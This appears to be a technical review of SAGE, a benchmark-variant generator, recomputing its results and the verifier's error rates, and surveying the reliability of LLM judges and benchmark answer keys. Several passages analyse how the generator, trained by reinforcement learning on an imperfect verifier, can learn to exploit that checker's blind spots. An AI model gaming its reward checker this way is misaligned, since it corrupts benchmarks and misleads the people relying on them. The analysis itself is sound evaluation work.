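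A small verifier makes this kind of training affordable. Two passes through 7,000 prompts, with eight candidates per prompt, require 112,000 verdicts. At the HellaSwag-Pro annotators' average pay of 1.98 RMB per question, human verdicts would have cost about 222,000 RMB, or $32,600 at 6.8 RMB to the dollar.

The disadvantage is that VariantGen is trained to produce variants that VariantQual accepts, even when VariantQual is wrong. The researchers acknowledge that VariantQual's errors can spread into the benchmark and that VariantGen may exploit them. An ingenious variant also earns the same reward as a trivial one, as long as both pass.

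VariantQual accepted 91.8 percent of the finished generator's candidates overall, but only 56 percent of its scenario refinements. If the seven types were equally common, the other six averaged 97.8 percent ((7 × 91.8 − 56) ÷ 6). At that rate, more reinforcement learning would do little to improve the generator on those six types, because groups in which all eight candidates pass have no effect on training. If every candidate has a 97.8 percent chance of passing, that happens in 84 percent of groups (0.978⁸).

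The 91.8 percent isn't comparable with the 46 percent of candidates kept for HellaSwag-Pro, because people judged the HellaSwag-Pro candidates. When people checked a sample of SAGE's variants, they accepted 86.6 percent, with lower rates for scenario refinement and critical testing. The researchers argue that variants breaking the rule for their type usually still change the question in a challenging way. Even if that's true, a model's correct answer will be marked wrong if the variant's answer key is wrong.

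### A business-law question in seven forms

The researchers also applied SAGE to MMLU without further fine-tuning. Their published example starts from a question about Jacques, Hedwig and Reyes, who want to form a business that can raise capital by selling equity shares to the public. The correct answer is a corporation, and the other options are an LLC (limited liability company), a PC (professional corporation) and an LLP (limited liability partnership). An accounting text, SPSCC's *Explain the Process of Securing Equity Financing through the Issuance of Stock*, also lists selling stock among the ways a corporation can obtain funds.

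| Type | What the new question asks | Answer in the key | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem restatement | They want to attract investors by offering equity shares. Which structure? | Corporation | Usable, but loses a detail |
| Negative transformation | Which structure should they not adopt? | LLC | Good |
| Scenario refinement | They now prefer a partnership that limits each partner's liability. Which structure? | LLP | Correct, but tests another fact |
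| Critical testing | New businesses can't sell shares to the public for five years. Which structure meets their immediate goal? | None of the four | Defensible |
| Causal inference | They should adopt a corporation. Why? | It can sell shares to the public | Gives the answer away |
| Reverse conversion | The three should form a corporation. What is the context? | The original scene | Gives the answer away |
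| Sentence ordering | Which order of four sentences is right? | 1-2-3-4 | Breaks the rule |

The restatement leaves out "to the public", the detail that most clearly points to a corporation. An LLC can also take on investors by selling them a stake. "Equity shares" still makes a corporation the best answer, but the question is less specific than the original.

The negated version is better than the barbell version because it is a complete question and stays grammatical with any of the options. Its other wrong options are a joint-stock company and a public limited company, so answering it also requires some knowledge of company types that the original didn't mention.

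The new facts in the scenario refinement almost state the phrase "limited liability partnership", so a model could answer correctly without knowing anything about selling shares. A model that knows all about shares could also still answer incorrectly. The critical testing question depends on the word "immediate", because a corporation would still be a good choice for three people who can wait five years.

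The causal question repeats that the three want to sell shares to the public, and the right answer is the only option that mentions doing so. In one wrong option, a corporation removes "all personal tax obligations", and in another it protects against liability even for fraud. A careful reader could reject both without studying business law. The reverse question is even easier, because only the right option names Jacques, Hedwig and Reyes. The other three options are about a family business that wants an LLC.

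Li and colleagues require the sentences in an ordering question to be out of order. But in SAGE's example they are already in the right order, so the answer is 1-2-3-4. Two of the four sentences also continue the story beyond the original question.

The researchers present all seven variants as following their rules. On a stricter reading, six do, and only the restatement, the negation and the critical test depend much on the fact behind the original question. The researchers also misdescribe two of the variants. The scenario refinement adds a preference about liability, which they call a "flexibility constraint", and the critical test adds a legal ban, which they call a "liquidity constraint".

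The right option comes first in four of the seven variants. The HellaSwag-Pro instructions put it first for the same four types, as do SAGE's instructions for causal questions. Unless the researchers shuffled the options before testing, the position of the right option could affect SAGE's scores too.

### Results for 12 models

The researchers tested GPT-4o and 11 open models from the Llama, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3 families. On the HellaSwag variants, Google's three Gemma 3 models fall within the range of the other open models, whose results are:

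| Model | OA (%) | ARA (%) | RLA (points) | CRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.7 | 31.8 | 21.8 | 20.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.5 | 32.8 | 26.7 | 22.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.7 | 34.1 | 30.6 | 24.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.5 | 35.7 | 35.9 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 54.1 | 32.5 | 21.6 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 60.5 | 34.7 | 25.8 | 23.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 66.2 | 36.7 | 29.5 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 71.8 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 29.3 |
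| GPT-4o | 74.2 | 65.7 | 11.4 | 50.7 |

As a share of the original score above guessing, the loss is almost the same for small and large models. It is 76 percent for the smallest Llama (21.8 ÷ 28.7) and 77 percent for the largest (35.9 ÷ 46.5), and 74 percent for the smallest Qwen3.5 and 73 percent for the largest. The researchers conclude that robustness lags behind ability, but they base this on the loss in absolute terms, which grows with model size.

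GPT-4o's published loss is wrong or comes from different data. Its OA minus its ARA is 8.5 points (74.17 − 65.68), not 11.4. The MMLU results have the same problem, with a difference of 26.8 points (94.12 − 67.33) and a published loss of 28.5. For the open models, the published losses match the subtraction to within rounding. The 95 percent margin of error for GPT-4o's ARA on the HellaSwag variants is also too small. With 16,800 variants, it should be 0.72 points by the formula used for the other models, but the table lists 0.66. Perhaps the researchers combined figures from more than one run.

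These are the MMLU results:

| Model | OA (%) | ARA (%) | RLA (points) | CRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.6 | 47.8 | 17.8 | 34.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74.8 | 49.6 | 25.2 | 40.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 75.2 | 49.2 | 26.0 | 39.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.1 | 45.5 | 6.6 | 27.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62.2 | 47.1 | 15.1 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.8 | 47.7 | 19.1 | 34.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.2 | 48.8 | 21.4 | 37.2 |
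| Qwen3.5 2B | 46.2 | 45.9 | 0.4 | 24.4 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 53.4 | 46.5 | 6.8 | 27.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 56.7 | 46.9 | 9.8 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 58.4 | 47.1 | 11.3 | 30.5 |
| GPT-4o | 94.1 | 67.3 | 28.5 | 64.8 |

The accuracies on the original questions are all multiples of 1/238, so the test apparently has 238 of these questions, or about four for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. For the open models, the margin of error on these accuracies is about 6 points.

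By robust loss, Qwen3.5 2B is the most robust of the 12 models and GPT-4o the least. The researchers mark Qwen's 0.4-point loss as the best result, although GPT-4o's accuracy on the variants was 21 points higher. They suggest that losses are smaller on MMLU because factual questions are less sensitive to changes of form. The open models' results fit that explanation, but GPT-4o lost about three times as many points on MMLU as on HellaSwag.

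The open models' ARA hardly varies. From Qwen3.5 2B to Gemma 3 27B, original accuracy rises by 29 points and accuracy on the variants by only 3.4. If accuracy on restatements rose as much as original accuracy, and accuracy on the other six types didn't change, ARA would rise by 4.1 points (29 ÷ 7). So the other six types may be almost useless for determining which open model knows more. This could happen if every model gets some variants right because they are so easy, like the reverse question about Jacques, Hedwig and Reyes, and nearly every model fails others because of the scoring.

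The researchers describe the benchmark as a diagnostic tool, not a definitive measure of whether a model has the underlying knowledge. They warn that variants can be harder or easier than their originals, or contain flaws that affect the answers, and recommend reading the scores alongside results by type and manual checks.

VariantQual also probably lacks the knowledge to check MMLU questions. It was trained to judge everyday scenes, and its base model is tiny. Qwen reports that even the newer and slightly larger Qwen3.5 0.8B scores only 48.5 percent on MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU, when it answers without reasoning first. The original answer key helps with checking restatements, but for a scenario refinement the verifier needs enough knowledge to tell whether the new answer is right.

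### Original accuracies compared with the developers' figures

SAGE's scores for original questions are often far below the ones that developers publish:

| Model | Test in SAGE | OA in SAGE (%) | Developer's figure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | HellaSwag | 60.8 | 77.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | HellaSwag | 64.5 | 84.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | HellaSwag | 66.2 | 85.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | MMLU | 65.6 | 59.6 |
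| Gemma 3 12B | MMLU | 74.8 | 74.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | MMLU | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | MMLU | 46.2 | 69.2 (MMLU-Redux) |
| Qwen3.5 4B | MMLU | 53.4 | 88.8 (MMLU-Redux) |
| Qwen3.5 9B | MMLU | 56.7 | 91.1 (MMLU-Redux) |
| Qwen3.5 35B | MMLU | 58.4 | 93.3 (MMLU-Redux) |

Google's HellaSwag scores, which NVIDIA's *Gemma 3 model* reproduces, come from base models that were given ten worked examples. SAGE's scores are 16 to 20 points lower, and the examples probably explain some of that gap. On MMLU, SAGE's scores are similar to Google's. Google used five examples for that test, according to the copy of its model card at AlphaNeural.

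For Qwen3.5, the gap on MMLU is 23 points for the smallest model and about 35 for the other three. The developers used MMLU-Redux, which corrects some of the questions, but those corrections are unlikely to explain a 35-point gap. More likely, the models did better in the developers' tests because they wrote out their answers. The developers' figure for the smallest model comes from a mode without reasoning, but Qwen lists the 35B model alongside others that reason before they answer. In SAGE, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma beats the largest Qwen3.5 model by 16 points, whereas the Qwen model leads by about 19 points in the developers' figures.

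SAGE appears to have scored its open models by likelihood. Seven older open models were tested on both HellaSwag-Pro and SAGE's version of HellaSwag, and their accuracies on the original questions differ by less than 3 points between the two. For HellaSwag-Pro, Li and colleagues scored those models by length-adjusted likelihood. Negation also causes the largest share of the loss in every model family in SAGE, as one would expect from likelihood scoring. If SAGE did use likelihood scoring, much of the open models' loss comes from the scoring method, and GPT-4o leads by 28 points on the HellaSwag variants partly because it could write out its answers.

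GPT-4o scored 88.6 percent on the original HellaSwag questions in HellaSwag-Pro but 74.2 percent in SAGE, a difference much too large to be due to the choice of questions. Its accuracy on the variants differs by only 4.5 points. So GPT-4o seems more robust in SAGE mainly because it did worse on the originals. That lower score may be due to a different prompt or a program that failed to read some of its answers.

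### Agreement with HellaSwag-Pro

The researchers' main evidence for SAGE's quality is that it ranks models in nearly the same order as HellaSwag-Pro. They compared the seven older models on all four measures, using Spearman's rank correlation ρ:

| Measure | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| OA | 1.000 |
| RLA | 1.000 |
| CRA | 0.964 |
| ARA | 0.857 |

The perfect agreement on OA says nothing about SAGE's variants, because OA uses only original HellaSwag questions. RLA mostly follows OA. In HellaSwag-Pro, the seven models' OA ranges over 12.9 points and their ARA over only 2.4, so subtracting ARA from OA leaves the order almost unchanged. CRA also depends heavily on OA. That leaves ARA as the only one of the four measures that tests the variants alone:

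| Model | ARA in HellaSwag-Pro (%) | Rank | ARA in SAGE (%) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 41.52 | 1 | 35.05 | 3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 41.27 | 2 | 35.46 | 1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 41.21 | 3 | 35.14 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 40.91 | 4 | 34.78 | 4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 40.21 | 5 | 34.26 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39.80 | 6 | 33.14 | 7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 39.13 | 7 | 33.43 | 6 |

With d for the difference between a model's two ranks and n for the number of models,

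ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 8) ÷ (7 × 48) = 0.857.

The agreement is good, but with only seven models the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.98. The models' HellaSwag-Pro scores are also too close for a demanding test. They differ by at most 2.4 points, and each has a margin of error of about 1.3 points, so even another set of human-checked variants might not give exactly the same order.

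A better comparison would include models with a wider range of scores. The Qwen2.5 models range from 38 to 48 percent on the English variants in HellaSwag-Pro, but the researchers left them out. They also left out Mixtral 8x22B and GPT-4o, though GPT-4o has scores on both tests. Adding GPT-4o, which ranks first on both, would have raised the correlation to 0.905, so the researchers don't seem to have chosen models to make SAGE look good.

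A rank correlation also ignores differences that affect all the models. All seven models scored 5.7 to 6.7 points lower on SAGE's variants than on HellaSwag-Pro's, but only 1.5 points lower on average on the originals. SAGE's variants are therefore harder, or more of them have faulty answer keys.

Success on the original is also more closely linked to success on the variant in SAGE than in HellaSwag-Pro. In HellaSwag-Pro, Llama 3 70B got 42 percent of variants right when it had answered the original correctly and 39 percent when it hadn't. In SAGE, the figures are 39 percent (27.72 ÷ 71.33) and 27 percent ((35.46 − 27.72) ÷ 28.67). For all seven models, the gap is between 3 and 6 points in HellaSwag-Pro and about 12 in SAGE. SAGE's variants may better test the same knowledge as the originals, or more of them may be close copies. Results by variant type would help to tell which, because close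 copies should mostly be among the restatements.

### The 25-fold saving

The researchers put the cost of their experiments at $284 and the cost of annotating HellaSwag-Pro at $7,064, about 25 times as much. The $7,064 matches the annotators' pay for all 24,260 candidates (24,260 × 1.98 RMB ÷ 6.8). The $284 excludes the cost of the human labels that SAGE needed for training.

VariantQual used 11,220 labelled variants for training and testing. At the same rate of pay, these would cost $3,267 (11,220 × 1.98 ÷ 6.8):

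| | Total cost | Variants | Cost per variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag-Pro | $7,064 | 11,200 | 63 cents |
| SAGE without labels | $284 | 16,800 | 1.7 cents |
| SAGE with labels | $3,551 | 16,800 | 21 cents |

With the cost of labels included, SAGE cost half as much as HellaSwag-Pro in total and a third as much per variant. Someone who already has the labels can fairly leave out that cost, in which case SAGE costs 1/37 as much per variant.

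Anyone who uses the trained models again spreads the cost of the labels over more variants. If each new benchmark of 16,800 variants cost another $284, the cost per variant after k benchmarks would be

($3,267 + $284 × k) ÷ (16,800 × k),

or 3.6 cents after ten. The real figure might be lower, since the $284 includes training and other experiments that nobody would need to repeat.

The trained models can be reused only while the questions and variant types stay similar. SAGE requires multiple-choice questions with a fixed set of options and one clear answer, and the researchers don't expect their findings to carry over directly to free-form answers or images. They also note that the seven variant types don't cover every way a model can fail. A new type would need its own labels, which would cost around $470 at the current average of about 1,600 per type, though the researchers expect a small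 number to be enough.

People still need to check the results. The researchers checked 350 variants, which would cost about $100 at the HellaSwag-Pro annotators' rate, more than a third of SAGE's stated budget. For medicine, law and finance, the researchers recommend a further review by experts, who would charge far more.

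## How reliable is automatic checking, and what do bad variants do to the results?

Automatic checkers accept most good variants but are much worse at rejecting bad ones. VariantQual, the small model that checks variants in SAGE, agrees with human labels 90 percent of the time, but it accepts about 36 percent of invalid variants and perhaps three quarters of the invalid variants from the generator that trained against it. Bad variants that pass the check can lower a strong model's score by nine points or more, and this drop looks just like a lack of robustness.

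### Why 90 percent accuracy is a weak result

Li and colleagues reported that VariantQual had an accuracy of 90.2 percent, a recall (the share of valid variants accepted) of 94.5 percent and an AUC of 79.1 percent on its 1,124 test variants. Its F1, which combines recall with the share of accepted variants that are valid, was 94.3 percent.

They don't publish the false acceptance rate, which is the share of invalid variants that the verifier lets through. It can be worked out from the other figures. If TP is the number of valid variants that VariantQual accepts, then

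F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + all errors).

1. VariantQual is wrong on 9.8 percent of 1,124 variants, or 110.
2. An F1 of 0.943 with 110 errors gives a TP of about 910.
3. These 910 are 94.5 percent of the valid variants, so about 963 variants are valid, or 86 percent of the test.
4. VariantQual therefore rejects 53 valid variants (963 − 910), and the other 57 errors are invalid variants that it accepts.
5. There are 161 invalid variants (1,124 − 963), so the false acceptance rate is 57 ÷ 161, or 35 percent.

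The AUC offers a check. VariantQual gives each variant a score of 0 or 1 and nothing in between. If the AUC comes from those scores, it equals the average of the accuracy on valid variants and the accuracy on invalid ones. The accuracy on invalid variants is then 2 × 79.1 − 94.5, or 63.7 percent, so 36.3 percent of them pass. Rounding in the published figures explains the small difference. One set of whole numbers fits all four figures:

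| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid variants | 914 | 53 | 967 |
| Invalid variants | 57 | 100 | 157 |

A program that accepted every variant would have 86 percent accuracy (967 of 1,124) and an F1 of 92.5 percent. VariantQual's accuracy is only four points higher.

Accuracy also understates the difference between VariantQual and the version that judges each criterion in a separate prompt. The separate-prompt version is 87.9 percent accurate, only 2.3 points below VariantQual, but its recall of 97.1 percent and AUC of 64.6 percent imply that it accepts about 68 percent of the invalid variants (100 − (2 × 64.6 − 97.1)).

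The same problem affects much larger models. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) asked 23 models whether multiple-choice questions broke each of 19 writing rules from education research. On student exams, people had found a violation in only about 7 percent of cases, so always answering "not flawed" was 93 percent accurate, and none of the models did better.

Cohen's κ corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

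κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

κ is 0 for a judge that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. Google's Gemma 3 27B matched the human labels 93 percent of the time on the exams, but its κ was only 0.02 because it found almost no faults. SAQUET, an older tool tuned on those same exams, had the same accuracy and a κ of 0.48. On questions from AI benchmarks, the best model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a κ of 0.53. VariantQual's κ works out at 0.59, which is respectable for such a small model, though it was trained on thousands of labelled examples of its one task.

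### The same verifier with worse candidates

How many bad variants end up in a benchmark also depends on how many the generator writes. Let v be the share of candidates that are valid, r the verifier's recall and f its false acceptance rate. By Bayes' rule, the share of accepted variants that are valid is

v × r ÷ (v × r + (1 − v) × f).

With VariantQual's rates of 0.945 and 0.363, this gives:

| Valid candidates (%) | Candidates accepted (%) | Accepted variants that are valid (%) |
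|---|---|---|
| 95 | 92 | 98 |
| 86 | 86 | 94 |
| 70 | 77 | 86 |
| 46 | 63 | 69 |

The middle column shows why a pass rate is a poor measure of quality. The pass rate matches the true share of valid candidates only when that share is about 87 percent. When the share is lower, the pass rate overstates it, because the verifier wrongly accepts more variants than it wrongly rejects.

The 46 percent in the last row is the share of candidates kept for HellaSwag-Pro, and the share that were valid is probably higher. In VariantQual, whose labels come from the same human checking, about 86 percent of the test variants are valid, though the SAGE team may have selected the better ones.

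For scenario refinement, however, the last row may be close to the truth. Li and colleagues report that only 45.6 percent of the scenario refinements written by Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max passed, compared with 98.6 percent of its restatements. If 46 percent of the refinements were valid and VariantQual made errors at its usual rates, nearly a third of those it accepted would be bad. Its error rates probably also differ by variant type, but the published figures don't give them separately.

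### What a generator learns from an imperfect verifier

SAGE trains its generator, VariantGen, by reinforcement learning on VariantQual's verdicts. Suppose VariantGen writes eight candidates for one question. Six are sound, one has two identical options, and one has a second option that a reasonable person could defend. VariantQual rejects the one with identical options but passes the one with two defensible answers, so seven candidates receive the reward. Under SAGE's training formula, each of the seven gets an advantage of 0.38 and the rejected one gets −2.65. Training therefore makes the variant with two defensible answers more likely, just as it does the six sound ones.

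Over many rounds of training, the faults that the verifier can detect become rare, while the others remain. If 14 of 100 candidates are invalid and the verifier rejects nine of them, it accepts the other five, a false acceptance rate of 36 percent. If training then removes six of the nine detectable faults and none of the others, the verifier accepts five of the eight remaining invalid candidates. Its false acceptance rate rises to 63 percent, although the benchmark still contains five bad variants.

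The problem is worse when the generator exploits the checker. If faults the checker can't detect are easier to produce than sound variants, the generator is rewarded more for producing them, and the number of bad variants in the benchmark rises.

### What the human audit of SAGE implies

Li and colleagues drew 50 variants of each of the seven types from SAGE's output and checked them by hand. They judged 86.6 percent valid, which is 303 of 350. VariantQual had accepted 91.8 percent of the trained generator's candidates. Together these figures give a rough false acceptance rate for VariantGen's own variants. Per 1,000 candidates:

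1. VariantQual accepts 918.
2. Of these, 795 are valid (918 × 0.866) and 123 are invalid.
3. If VariantQual still accepts 94.5 percent of valid variants, there were 841 valid candidates (795 ÷ 0.945).
4. The other 159 were invalid, and 123 of them passed, which is 77 percent.

About three quarters of the generator's invalid variants seem to pass the automatic check, compared with 36 percent of those in the labelled test.

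The estimate assumes that the recall of 94.5 percent holds for VariantGen's variants, which it may not. But even if all 82 rejected candidates were invalid, 60 percent of the invalid candidates would still have passed (123 ÷ 205). The audit also gave every type equal weight, but scenario refinements, which often fail, are rarer among the accepted candidates that make up the 91.8 percent. Correcting for that would lower the estimate a little. Sampling error in the audit alone gives the estimate a range of about 73 to 81 percent.

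The largest uncertainty is whether the auditors were stricter than the annotators whose labels trained VariantQual. If VariantQual's error rates hadn't changed, about 98 percent of the accepted variants would have been valid by the annotators' standard, and auditors applying that standard would have found about six bad variants in 350. The auditors found 47. Some extra strictness would be normal, but if they had also rejected 5 percent of the variants that met the annotators' standard, that would have added only about 17, for a total of about 23, half the number they found.

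VariantQual appears to have a blind spot for critical testing variants, in which none of the original options should fit any more. It accepted every one that the trained generator produced, even though human auditors reported lower rates of valid variants for two types, critical testing and scenario refinement. By contrast, VariantQual rejected 44 percent of the scenario refinement candidates.

Reinforcement learning may not be the main cause. It raised the pass rate only from 90.5 to 91.8 percent, or about seven more accepted variants in a test of 560. Quality could have fallen while the pass rate held steady, but a simpler explanation is that VariantQual learned to judge from variants that a large model had written for HellaSwag-Pro. A generator with 0.6 billion parameters probably makes different mistakes. Auditing the generator from before reinforcement learning would separate the two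 causes, but the only published audit was done afterwards.

### Correcting a pass rate, and when the correction fails

There is a standard way to correct for a judge's errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen proposed in 1978 for medical screening tests. If p is the share that the judge accepts, the estimated true share is

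v = (p − f) ÷ (r − f).

For SAGE, the formula gives (0.918 − 0.363) ÷ (0.945 − 0.363), so 95 percent of VariantGen's candidates would be valid. The human audit implies about 84 percent. The formula is sound, but it needs values of r and f that hold for the variants being judged, and VariantQual's values come from variants by a different writer.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measures a judge's quality by Youden's J, which is the rate at which it accepts good answers (r) minus the rate at which it accepts bad ones (f). J is 0 for a judge that accepts both equally often and 1 for a judge that makes no mistakes. Any mismatch in the error rates gets divided by J, so a weak judge magnifies it.

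Fiedler had models grade two other models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On biology questions, Mistral Large's grading had a J of 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's. A correction that used one set of error rates for both graded models could rank the worse one above the better one with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each graded model before relying on a shared correction.

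The equivalent for variants would be measuring the verifier's error rates separately for each generator and variant type. VariantQual's overall J is 0.58, but on VariantGen's candidates it is only about 0.17 (0.945 − 0.775) by the estimate above.

### Large models as judges

A much larger verifier model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, then judge one another's feedback. People labelled the feedback from six models and found about 7.5 percent of it invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96 percent of the valid feedback but caught less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback.

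A judge with exactly those rates would be 90.7 percent accurate (0.925 × 0.96 + 0.075 × 0.25), slightly worse than accepting everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5 percent, but accepted only 83.8 percent of the valid feedback. That makes it about 82 percent accurate, so choosing a judge by accuracy would rule out the one that best distinguished valid from invalid feedback. The newest of these models date from the first half of 2025, and newer ones may well catch more. Judging feedback on code is also a different task from judging variants.

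Adding more judges helped only a little. A majority vote of all 14 caught 19.2 percent of the invalid feedback. When four votes were enough to reject an item, the group caught 30.9 percent and still accepted 95.5 percent of the valid feedback. Jain and colleagues used the human labels to help choose the four-vote threshold, so a new project would need its own labels to set one.

Votes add little information when the judges make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between votes in juries made up of a single Qwen3 model, and of 0.66 to 0.71 in MiniMax juries. If n votes have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as precise as that of

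n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent votes. Five Qwen3 votes with a correlation of 0.95 are therefore worth 1.04 independent votes, and five MiniMax votes with a correlation of 0.7 are worth 1.3.

This is why the one-in-ten-billion error rate that Hao and colleagues calculated for their Putnam variants is far too low. Their manual audit is better evidence. It found no serious errors in about 105 variants, so the true error rate is probably below 2.8 percent (the value of p that solves (1 − p)¹⁰⁵ = 0.05).

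Consistent verdicts don't prove that a judge is good either, since a judge that always chose the first answer would also give the same verdict every time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes judges that repeat their verdicts almost perfectly but are severely biased towards whichever answer comes first.

Paraphrases are easier to check because the verifier only has to compare two wordings, not find a new answer. Faghih and colleagues asked a model whether two wordings could replace each other in the same context, with the same assumptions and no added or missing conditions. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), five people reviewed 1,072 pairs that had passed an automatic check of this kind. They agreed with the check on 96.9 percent of the pairs from SimpleQA, 98.0 percent from TruthfulQA and 97.7 percent from GSM8K.

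Fewer than 3 in 100 paraphrases in the finished set changed the question, which is a good result. But people saw only pairs that had passed the check, so its false acceptance rate can't be calculated from these figures. A generator that almost never changes the meaning would produce the same result without any check.

### What bad variants do to the scores

Let e be the share of variants that are invalid, a the model's accuracy on the valid ones, and b how often its answer matches the key on the invalid ones. The measured accuracy is

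(1 − e) × a + e × b,

which is e × (a − b) lower than the true accuracy. Suppose a model gets 95 percent of sound questions right, whatever their form, and SAGE's audit figure of 13.4 percent invalid holds for the whole test. If the model matches the key on invalid variants no more often than by guessing, its score is

0.866 × 95 + 0.134 × 25 = 85.6 percent.

It appears to lose nine points to rewording, although it has no such weakness.

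The value of b depends on what is wrong with the variant:

| Fault | Likely match with the key (%) | Loss for the 95 percent model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rule for its type, but has one right answer and a correct key | 95 | 0 |
| Two equally good answers | about 48 | 6.4 |
| No way to tell the right answer | 25 | 9.4 |
| Clear question with the wrong answer in the key | close to 0 | 12.7 |

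SAGE's 13.4 percent figure combines these faults. The fault in the last row hurts good models most, because the more a model knows, the less often its answers match a wrong answer key.

Bad variants therefore lower the scores of strong models more than those of weak ones. With the same 13.4 percent of invalid variants and the same b of 25 percent, a model with a true accuracy of 60 percent loses only 4.7 points. The stronger model then looks less robust, even though neither has trouble with changes of form. Their order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 35 points to 30.

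The formula can also be used to estimate roughly how much of the published losses bad variants could explain. In SAGE's HellaSwag test, GPT-4o got 74.2 percent of the original questions right and lost 8.5 points on the variants. With 13.4 percent of the variants invalid and b at 25 percent, the expected loss from invalid variants alone is 6.6 points (0.134 × (74.2 − 25)), so they could account for most of the 8.5-point loss.

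Faulty variants have a smaller effect on the HellaSwag-Pro results. GPT-4o's English score fell 18.5 points from 88.6 percent. Even if the model never matches a faulty key, faulty variants explain at most 4.4 points of that loss if they make up 5 percent of the set, and at most 9.7 points if they make up 11 percent, the upper end of the plausible range. The open models' HellaSwag losses of 22 to 36 points in SAGE are also too large for 13.4 percent of bad variants to explain alone.

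Invalid variants are probably not spread evenly across types. If five of SAGE's seven types were 95 percent valid, the other two, scenario refinement and critical testing, would have to average 66 percent for the overall figure to be 86.6 ((7 × 86.6 − 5 × 95) ÷ 2). A model that answers 95 percent of valid variants correctly and guesses on the invalid ones would then score 71 percent on these two types. Someone reading the results by type could wrongly conclude that the model can't adapt to new facts.

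### Errors that come from the source benchmark

Some questions are faulty before anyone rewrites them. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each subject, to create MMLU-Redux. They estimate that 6.5 percent of all MMLU questions contain an error, but the rate varies widely between subjects. In virology it is 57 percent, mostly because of wrong answers in the key. For example, the key marks sending the American army to West Africa as the correct way to prevent Ebola outbreaks.

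In virology, ten leading models averaged 58 percent on all questions and 91 percent on the questions without errors. Solving the formula above for b gives (58 − 0.43 × 91) ÷ 0.57, so the models matched the answer key on about a third of the flawed questions. That is a little better than guessing, as one would expect when some of the flawed questions are merely unclear and still have the right key.

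Gema and colleagues also report large changes in ranking once the flawed questions are removed. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, goes from 16th in virology to first. But the 16th place seems to come from a leaderboard of more than 50 models and the first place from a comparison of only ten, so most of that jump isn't a real change. Those ten models also score within a few points of one another on about 43 sound questions, and several are tied for first.

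Variants can inherit these errors. A restatement keeps the original answer, so if the key is wrong, a model that knows the fact gets both versions wrong. This lowers its accuracy on both originals and variants, so it adds little to the robust loss. Negations can work differently because, under the HellaSwag-Pro rules, the original "right" answer becomes a wrong option and something less plausible becomes the key. If the new question asked what would not prevent Ebola outbreaks, a well-informed model might sensibly choose sending the army and be marked wrong.

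Estimates of how many HellaSwag questions are flawed vary with the judge. In the annotation by Chizhov and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash found a wrong best answer in 1.1 percent of questions and more than one acceptable answer in 8.0 percent. The models that Balepur and colleagues used found more than one right answer in 18 percent, more than twice as many, so at least one of the judges must be far off or using a different standard. Chizhov and colleagues also cite a broader count from a 2023 blog post by Chen, who estimated from a sample of 300 that 36 percent of the questions contain some kind of error.

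Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned parts of 15 older benchmarks to make what they call platinum benchmarks, on which a perfect score should be possible. They gave each question to several leading models and read every question that any model got wrong. On most of the benchmarks, faulty questions or answer keys caused more than half of the models' apparent failures. Only 2 of the 270 high-school mathematics questions from MMLU were bad, a much smaller share than among its virology questions.

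One of their examples shows how automatic negation could go wrong. SQuAD2.0, a reading test, includes questions that the passage can't answer. A worker wrote one of them by changing "is" to "isn't" in an existing question, which produced "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?"

Reading only the questions that models miss saves time, but it biases the cleaning. It finds wrong answer keys that lower models' scores and overlooks those that match the models' own mistakes, so Vendrow and colleagues call their error counts a lower bound. If someone cleaned a benchmark's variants this way but not the originals, they would remove mainly the faults that lower variant scores, and the robust loss would look too small.

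Finding errors with models alone has worked poorly so far. In tests by Gema and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus found 49 percent of the flawed MMLU questions when it was given worked examples and reasoned before answering. When given Wikipedia passages, it found 83 percent, but its F1 was only 29 percent, so it must also have flagged many sound questions. Newer models may do better, but the result is a reason to test a new judge on questions with known errors before trusting it.

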